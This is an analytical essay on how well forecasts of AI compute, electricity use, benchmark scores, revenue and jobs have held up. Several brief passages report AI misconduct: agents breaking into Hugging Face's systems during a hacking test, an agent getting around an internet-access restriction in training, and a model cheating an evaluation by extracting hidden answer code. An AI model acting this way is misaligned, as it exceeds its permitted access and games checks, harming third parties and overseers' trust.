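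The reason is how OpenAI divided compute between pretraining and post-training, the later stage in which developers might, for example, reward a model for correct solutions to problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then improved post-training so much that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves the performance that previously required $200 million and $2 million.

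OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a larger model. According to Epoch AI, that would have required more experiments, data and time than the company could spare while Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. But a forecaster who knew the exact capacity of every data centre in 2025 would still have missed the change, because it depended on a new training method and on competition.

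OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so how much compute a company has is a poor predictor of how much its next training run will use.

The phrase "the trend in training compute" is ambiguous because the models trained with the most compute have often not been the best ones. Compute for the world's largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, which would amount to a factor of 56 in two and a half years. Yet Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI expected the two trends to converge again and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, since developers would soon exhaust the easy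 gains from post-training.

In 2026, developers also left computing capacity idle for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

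The effect of such a pause depends on what the forecast is about. A site that would otherwise run all year loses about 4% of its annual compute in a two-week pause, which is less than the uncertainty about utilisation. But if the forecast is that a particular model will finish training in August, the same two weeks can determine whether it is right.

### World electricity and the Texas queue

Forecasts of data-centre electricity use are much less stable for a single place than for the world. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity, and projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. The world total for 2035 is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of two, but the time it takes to build power stations, grid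 equipment and chip factories rules out more extreme figures.

A planner in Texas might start from companies' requests to connect to the grid. By November 2025, large users had requested 226 gigawatts from ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, up from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024. The highest demand the grid had ever met was about 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for roughly 73% of the requests, or 165 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency's projection for data centres worldwide in 2030 is equivalent to an average of 108 gigawatts.

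The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because companies request their maximum power and use less on average. But even if the data centres in the queue ran at half their maximum, they would use three-quarters as much electricity as the agency expects all the world's data centres to use. Developers clearly won't build most of them by 2030. A request costs little compared with a data centre, and a developer may apply in several places before choosing a site.

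A physical limit on total electricity use doesn't determine how companies will divide it between places. If a developer builds a data centre in Ohio instead of Texas, world electricity use barely changes, but the Texas forecast is wrong by the full size of the project. Benestad (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*, describes a similar problem in climate modelling: global models have a "minimum skilful scale", below which they are not built to supply detail. Forecasts of data-centre electricity use also seem unreliable for areas the size of Texas or smaller.

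A local forecast can still be good if it uses better evidence than the queue. For example, a project with a signed grid contract, a poured foundation and delivered transformers is unlikely to move elsewhere.

### Algorithmic efficiency has no known ceiling nearby

Training compute matters to most users only because it produces capability, and the amount of capability per operation keeps changing. Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. Published estimates of the annual improvement range from about 3 times to about 60 times. There must be some minimum amount of compute needed to reach a given performance, but nobody knows what it is.

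The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis using the abilities measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, their estimates were higher but broadly consistent with the earlier work.

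Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate in the range. Scher examined how quickly later developers matched a level of capability that someone else had already reached, and how little compute they needed. Later developers know that the level is attainable and can train on the outputs of stronger models, so the compute they need can fall very quickly even if the best models improve slowly. The figure can help predict when a small firm will be able to train a model as good as today's best, but not how much better the best model will be next year.

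In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed or replaced individual innovations in small models. They could explain less than a hundredfold improvement between 2012 and 2023, whereas earlier work had estimated 22,000-fold. Much of the gap came from the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. The same invention can therefore be a small improvement in a university laboratory and an enormous one at OpenAI, so no single annual rate of progress is correct for both.

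Differences in the annual rate also compound. Over three years, an improvement of 3 times a year amounts to 27 times, while 60 times a year amounts to 216,000. The two rates measure different things, so they shouldn't be treated as the ends of one error range. But a forecaster who multiplies a well-constrained estimate of compute by an efficiency rate from the wrong study can be wrong by a factor of thousands, even if she estimated the power supply carefully.

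AI systems that assist with AI research make the rate harder still to predict. Suppose that every month of progress produces tools that save researchers a fraction *f* of a month, and that they use the time saved to make further progress, which saves time in the same proportion. One month of work then yields

**1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f) months of progress**

If *f* is 0.3, the sum is 1.4 months, and a forecaster who guessed 0.4 would get 1.7, which is only slightly too high. But if *f* is 0.8, the sum is 5 months, and a forecaster who guessed 0.9 would get 10, which is twice the correct figure. When *f* reaches 1, the sum has no limit.

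This simple model leaves out any need for new hardware. If experiments use most of a company's compute, faster programmers may wait longer for chips, and then the limits on power and chip production would also limit research. Sarma and colleagues describe this view alongside two others, in which research speeds up gradually or suddenly. They also note that a rising share of automated research doesn't prove that progress is accelerating, because developers may need the automation just to keep up the present pace.

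### Weaker limits on revenue, adoption and jobs

No conservation law applies to the revenue of AI companies or to the number of agents in a support centre. Other constraints hold such quantities steady for a while, but they are weaker than physical limits because people can change or avoid them. How much these constraints help a forecaster depends on the period the forecast covers.

Some limits are accounting identities, equations that are true by definition. The number of agents a call centre needs equals the number of calls that people handle, multiplied by the minutes per call and divided by the minutes an agent works. If software takes over 30% of the work at a centre with 200 agents, the remaining work needs 140. But if faster service attracts 43% more work of the same kind, the centre needs 200 agents again. The identity holds in both cases. It can reveal contradictions, such as a plan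 that halves the number of agents but assumes the same number and length of calls, but it can't predict how many customers will call.

Budgets also limit growth. Suppose the largest training run costs $500 million, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, and the cost triples every year. After five years a run costs about $120 billion, and after eight years more than $3 trillion. Investors would stop paying at some point, so the trend must end. This calculation doesn't show when, because a company can afford larger runs as its revenue grows, and forecasters have been wrong about revenue before.

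A scale that stops at 100% prevents large errors near the top. If a model scores 95% on a test, nobody can underestimate its successor by more than 5 points. The same holds for the share of firms that use AI. But forecasts become less informative as they approach the limit. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Many later models then clustered in the high 80s, as Sarma and colleagues recount, so a forecast of "high 80s" would have been accurate but of little use for telling the models apart. The limit applies only to that test, and researchers can always write a harder one.

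Laws and institutions usually change slowly. A support centre has a lease, labour contracts and a client who approves new software once a year, so next month's headcount is easy to predict. Over three years these constraints loosen, and some change suddenly. If a legislature gave callers the right to speak to a person, the centre would need more agents however good its software was.

The table sets out what limits each quantity and who could move the limit:

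| Quantity | Main limit | Who could move the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at one site next year | Power and installed chips | Almost nobody in the time available |
| World data-centre electricity in 2030 | Power stations, grids and chip factories | Investors and governments, over several years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | None known nearby | Researchers |
| Score on one benchmark | The scale stops at 100% | Whoever writes the next test |
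| Revenue of AI companies | Customers' budgets | Customers |
| Agents in one centre | Number and length of calls | The company, its clients and legislators |

Only the first two limits are physical, and one of them applies to a single site. Revenue and algorithmic efficiency are broad quantities, but a forecaster can rule out far fewer values for them than for next year's compute at that site.

### When a forecast changes what happens

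People respond to forecasts, so a forecast can help bring about or prevent the outcome it describes. Social scientists call this reflexivity, and it affects climate projections too. The Earth's atmosphere doesn't respond to predictions, but governments may cut emissions after reading them, which is why climate scientists usually publish separate projections for different levels of emissions.

Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. The US semiconductor industry later built its shared plans around that pace, so suppliers developed the next generation of machines on schedule, and firms expected to lose customers if they fell behind. Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The forecast came true partly because companies used it to coordinate their work.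 Coordination could not have made it come true if the next generation of chips had been physically impossible.

Forecasts of AI progress can help bring about what they predict. If investors believe that compute will keep growing, they pay for data centres, and compute grows. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. A developer who is warned that a model may become dangerous could delay training, so the danger does not appear on the predicted date. A later comparison of forecasts with outcomes would count the first forecast as a success and the second as a failure, although the second may have been more useful.

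The planner faces the same problem with the consultant's forecast of 140 agents. If her managers believe it, they may stop hiring. Support centres lose staff quickly, so the headcount could fall from 200 to 140 by the end of 2027 even if the software answered hardly any calls. The consultant would appear to have been right, and to find out whether he was, she would need to check waiting times, overtime and the number of calls the software settled without an agent.

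## How forecasts of benchmarks, capability trends and revenue turned out

Few AI forecasts are precise enough to check, and most of those cover only a year or so. The fullest record comes from a survey that asked people to forecast benchmark scores, risk ratings, company revenue and public opinion for the end of 2025. They were close on most benchmarks, but they put the combined revenue of three AI companies at about half the actual figure, even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

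### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

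The five benchmark questions concerned the best score that any AI system would reach by 31 December 2025:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score in late 2024, before o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
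| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a system scores 0 if it doesn't improve the code it starts with and 1 if it matches an expert's reference solution. On the other four benchmarks, the respondents' median forecasts implied an average gain of 33 percentage points over the year. The actual average gain was 40, so they predicted most of that year's very fast progress.

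The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast was 40%. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, it would have published a forecast of roughly 10%. Forecasts made with later information could also be too high. In May 2025, the Epoch AI researcher who went on to analyse the survey expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%.

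Part of the error on Cybench came from an outdated starting point. The respondents saw a best score of 35% and forecast a rise of 27 points, to 62%. Binksmith and colleagues later discovered that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the same 27 points to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

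SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. In Epoch AI's own tests, all the models combined had solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required a single system to do slightly better than all of them together. An update to OSWorld in July altered most of its tasks, so the forecast and the result aren't quite comparable.

The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy (a model's ability to act and adapt without people), and 30% for a rise from medium to high in help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The respondents gave 40% to a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so that forecast can't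 be scored.

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three answered questions give

**(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26**

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. However, whether the forecasts did well depends on how the organisers treated the weapons question. In May 2025 they expected to leave it unanswered, because OpenAI had changed the definition of that category too, but at the end of the year they counted it as a yes. Without that question, the score is a respectable 0.14.

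The respondents forecast the share of Americans who would tell the pollster Gallup that computers or advancing technology were the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

For each numerical question, more than a third of respondents also gave a range they considered 80% likely to contain the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark average is limited evidence of good calibration, because all the ranges for a given benchmark were tested against the same result. One surprising result on SWE-bench Verified would have made most of its 146 ranges wrong.

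Earlier forecasts had been much too low. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasts on the platform Hypermind of AI scores on benchmarks in June 2022. Forecasters expected a best score of about 13% on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and the result was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records on other questions, gave it a 2.3% chance. AI models achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

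The institute now surveys experts every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. AI Digest's respondents did better than these earlier groups, perhaps because they followed the field more closely, though people who always expect fast progress would also look skilful in a year when progress was fast.

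### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The respondents' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it exceeds the total for the year.

Some people may have misread the question, which asked for annualised revenue, and forecast the year's total instead. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, says on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she did. Her forecast of about $17 billion was very close to the actual total for 2025. But she doubts that the misreading caused her error, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was annualised, by a plausible growth rate. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue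 and only two to the full year. The other 22 were too vague to classify.

The starting figure is a better explanation. The survey materials gave $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion, Epoch AI estimates. The error then divides into two parts:

1. A forecast of $16 billion from a start of $4.7 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4.
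2. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion.
3. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, which takes $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion.

The outdated starting figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and the growth rate made it too low by a further factor of 1.4, which together give the total error of 1.9. The outdated figure therefore accounts for nearly half the error in proportional terms, if people multiplied a starting figure by a growth rate. Some may instead have had a dollar amount in mind, such as OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which the survey materials mentioned. Better data might not have changed their answers much.

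Adding up three companies' revenues did little to protect against either error, because OpenAI alone brought in about $20 billion, roughly two-thirds of the total, and the companies sold similar products to similar customers.

For December 2026, Cotra forecasts revenue of $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and the same chance of more than $300 billion. The upper figure is five times the lower one, even though the date was less than a year away when she made the forecast.

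### Two trends carried forward

Forecasters can also test a method by applying it to old data and comparing the answer with what followed. Take the ECI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI put the trend at about 15 points a year. Thirteen months of that growth gives

**150 + 15 × 13/12 ≈ 166**

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167. At 15 points a year, the one-point difference is less than a month of progress. However, Epoch AI had calculated that rate from data that ran to December 2025, so the first four of the thirteen months are not an independent test of the trend.

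Cotra's forecast is a cleaner test. Around the start of 2026, when the top score on Epoch AI's index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, she forecast that it would reach 169 by the end of December. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 167, which was three points above the straight line from 154 to 169, or a little over two months ahead. This is a good result for a forecast made eight months earlier, but the comparison is rough because top scores rise in steps and Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and changed its statistical method.

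The same exercise goes much worse for the time horizon. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes in METR's later estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days afterwards. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for that date is

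**60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours**

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times as long.

METR changed its methods between the two measurements. In January 2026, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and switched to different testing software. The 60-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from this revised test, and the original estimate was slightly lower. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated results for recent models by up to a quarter and had affected older ones less. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes that correction, but the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not.

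Other choices change the estimates more. If METR had used only its private tasks, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would have been 7 hours 11 minutes (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Other reasonable curves lower recent estimates by up to 35%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The seven-month trend was therefore too low even if the true value is at the bottom of the interval, and it could have been too low by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to 20.

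The two tests differ mainly in the age of the data behind the growth rate. The ECI forecast used a recent rate, while the time-horizon forecast averaged over the slower years since 2019. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, 15 points a year means a doubling about every four months. Starting from 60 minutes, that rate gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 7 hours, inside METR's interval. A forecaster in February 2025 could not have done this calculation, because the index did not yet exist, but METR's original paper mentioned that the trend might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the later update, only six data points supported the faster rate.

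### How the choice of years changes a forecast

By January 2026, METR had three doubling times for the same measure, depending on which models it included. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the longest time horizon at that point, 320 minutes. Extending each trend from there by one year gives very different forecasts:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
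|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest. Using the same measurements and method, one forecaster would expect AI systems to manage tasks that take a person half a 40-hour week, while another would expect them to manage tasks that take more than two such weeks.

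A longer period provides more models and reduces the effect of chance, but it also includes years when developers built AI systems differently. A shorter period follows the current pace but depends on a few models. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know why the pace changed and whether the cause will last, which the fit alone doesn't show. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. If that is right, the 89-day trend will overestimate growth, though it could underestimate growth if AI systems are speeding up research.

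The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 with its older tasks and 131 days with the revised test, although the models were mostly the same. The shorter doubling time raises growth over a year from 4.6 times to 6.9 times. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon also rose, from 138 minutes to 214.

The estimates rest on fewer tasks than a reader might guess from the smooth chart. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original set that took people between one and four hours, the range where most of the progress of 2025 occurred. In the revised set, 31 tasks take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the results are.

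There were too few reliable measurements to show which period gave the best forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the three trends over those ten weeks gives about 7, 8 and 9 hours, all within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts for November are above that limit.

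In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Comparing results from before and after that change will need the same care as comparing them across the January revision.

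Poleg's *Data Dashboard* reports later METR fits, with models up to April 2026, that give doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Both are close to the January values. The trends have therefore been fairly stable for a given range of years, and the choice of range has remained the larger source of uncertainty.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI systems automate AI research and then far surpass people by the end of 2027. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of the story's writers, said its timeline was similar to the lead author's median when they began writing. They wanted specific hypotheses, even where a particular one was unlikely, so the story follows a single path without ranges. Readers can therefore check its speed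 against events but can't check its calibration.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) did so by estimating a pace for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the story, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Overall, the project put the pace at about 65%, with large differences between quantities:

| Quantity | In AI 2027 | Result |
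|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The 65% figure depends on how the project weighted its 15 predictions. Seven concerned compute, which mostly grew on schedule. To keep these seven from dominating the result, the project averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

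The project's model forecast growth in the time horizon well, but the curve that the project originally published, which contained an error, was much too fast. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model and 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

The project attributes its weak score on how much AI speeds up software research mainly to its own starting estimate, which it later lowered. It also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice. These judgments deserve less weight than the numerical results because the project was grading its own loosely worded claims. It repeated the grading later in 2026, after removing some of the older predictions, and put the overall pace at roughly 70 to 90%. In a reply on the website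 Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the story since the first grading.

Evidence from November 2026 is mixed. After studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). AI 2027 predicted that AI would be speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. The commentator Zvi concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that reality is several months ahead of that scenario.

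The comparison is loose, because METR estimated the speed of overall progress, while the story gives a figure for software research. A true value near 1.3 would also put actual progress well behind the story. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range themselves.

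In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using data on work inside AI companies. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, and those in AI 2027 are more than 100 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the ECI horizons are three or four times too long and those in AI 2027 are ten times too long. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

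Both findings could be true if AI systems have improved quickly on tasks with checkable answers and more slowly on other work. METR's November update supports this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth on some capabilities is still exponential, but that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

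### Were the aggregates easier to forecast?

To compare errors measured in points, hours and dollars, we can work out when each quantity reached its predicted level. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours) in August 2025, so it had already passed the 3.2 hours that the seven-month trend gave for February 2026. The dates below for the other quantities assume steady progress over the year, and those for Cybench and revenue use the corrected starting figures.

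| Forecast | Type | Predicted | Measured | When the predicted level came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, September 2026 | Index | 166 | 167 | Less than a month early |
| Time horizon, February 2026 | Index | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | About six months early |
| Revenue of three companies, December 2025 | Total | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | About five months early |
| Cybench, December 2025 | Single benchmark | 62% | 82% | About six months early |
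| OSWorld, December 2025 | Single benchmark | 60% | 72.6% | About three months early |
| FrontierMath, December 2025 | Single benchmark | 40% | 40.7% | Almost on time |
| SWE-bench Verified, December 2025 | Single benchmark | 88% | 80.9% | Not by the end of the year |

The broad quantities were no easier to forecast than the single benchmarks. Within the survey, averaging forecasts reduced the error a little. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the typical error was 10 points, while the average of the four forecasts was 6.5 points too low. Averaging would have helped more if most of the errors had not been in the same direction.

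The accurate ECI forecast used a recent growth rate that then stayed nearly constant. The time-horizon forecast used an old rate, and the revenue forecast used a rate that actual growth then exceeded. These results support only a narrower version of the claim that aggregates are reliable. If a capability index has grown steadily in the recent past, a forecaster can reasonably extend its trend for about a year, as long as she states the result in the index's own units. The results give no similar reason to trust revenue forecasts, although revenue is also an aggregate.

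Even this narrower claim rests on little evidence. If the errors on the survey's five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the five results would provide about as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent results. All five also cover the same year, in which reasoning models improved quickly. A year without a new training method, or one with long safety pauses, could produce errors in the other direction on every question.

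Five results would be too few even if they were independent. Suppose that a forecaster's 80% ranges really contain the outcome only 60% of the time. The chance that at least four of her five ranges turn out right is

**5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.34**

An overconfident forecaster therefore has a one-in-three chance of appearing well calibrated.

An accurate forecast for one year is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the next decade. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff members who shared their results came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. But across all respondents, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were too similar for the results to show which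 was right about the 2030s.

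## How predictions for particular jobs and workplaces turned out

Predictions about particular jobs are harder to grade than forecasts of benchmark scores, because people state them even less precisely. People tend to remember the spectacular failures, so a count of famous cases would exaggerate how often such predictions fail. But a few cases have good measurements, which show where forecasters went wrong in reasoning from AI's capabilities to its effects on jobs. In radiology, software and laboratory biology, most forecasters expected too much because they assumed that people using AI would achieve in practice what it could do in tests. Predictions about entry-level employment have partly come true, but researchers disagree about the cause.

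### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but he allowed that it could take until 2026. The New Republic quotes him as saying, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

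Gans, an economist who heard the speech, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about how well software would read images. The advice also assumed that hospitals would use the software in place of doctors, and that demand for scans would not grow fast enough to keep doctors busy.

The advice was clearly wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes the economist Christoph Herpfer, who says the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. The 10% figure is one economist's statement, but rising pay and unfilled jobs indicate a shortage.

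It is less clear how far the prediction about image reading came true. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic who saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with an AI tool she helped develop. Rad AI, a company whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, aims to save a doctor nearly an hour per shift. Both figures come from people who built the tools and concern only time, so they don't show whether software reads scans in general more accurately than doctors do.

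According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now says that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon. He also says that he was right about the direction, since AI makes radiologists more efficient and accurate.

Software that reads medical images better didn't reduce the number of radiologists, partly because of limits on how hospitals can use it. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software missed a tumour. And radiologists do other work, such as advising other doctors, monitoring patients and sometimes carrying out procedures. Herpfer argues that when software shortens one task, doctors spend more time on their other tasks.

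Demand also grew, with radiology caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. With 25% more scans, software has to save doctors 20% of their time per scan just to keep the number of doctors constant (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). An ageing population and wider insurance coverage account for some of the increase, but AI tools, which reduced the work per scan, also contributed by making scans cheaper and faster to produce.

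Hinton's advice may have made the shortage slightly worse. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and someone who had started training in 2017 would be working in a hospital now. This evidence is only anecdotal, and radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties.

This case is only limited reassurance for the planner. No insurer requires a person to answer a question about a late parcel, so software that can resolve such calls faces fewer obstacles than software that can read scans.

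### Experienced programmers with AI tools

Programming also has few legal obstacles, and programmers took up AI tools quickly. Forecasters nevertheless overestimated how much time the tools would save in a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The trial had four steps:

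1. Each programmer listed real tasks from the project, such as faults to repair. The tasks took two hours on average.
2. The programmer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A random draw, equivalent to a coin toss, decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task.
4. The programmer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported how long it took, including any changes that a reviewer requested.

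Of the 246 tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. When AI was allowed, most programmers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could also work without AI. The programmers defined every task before the draw, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one task into several.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

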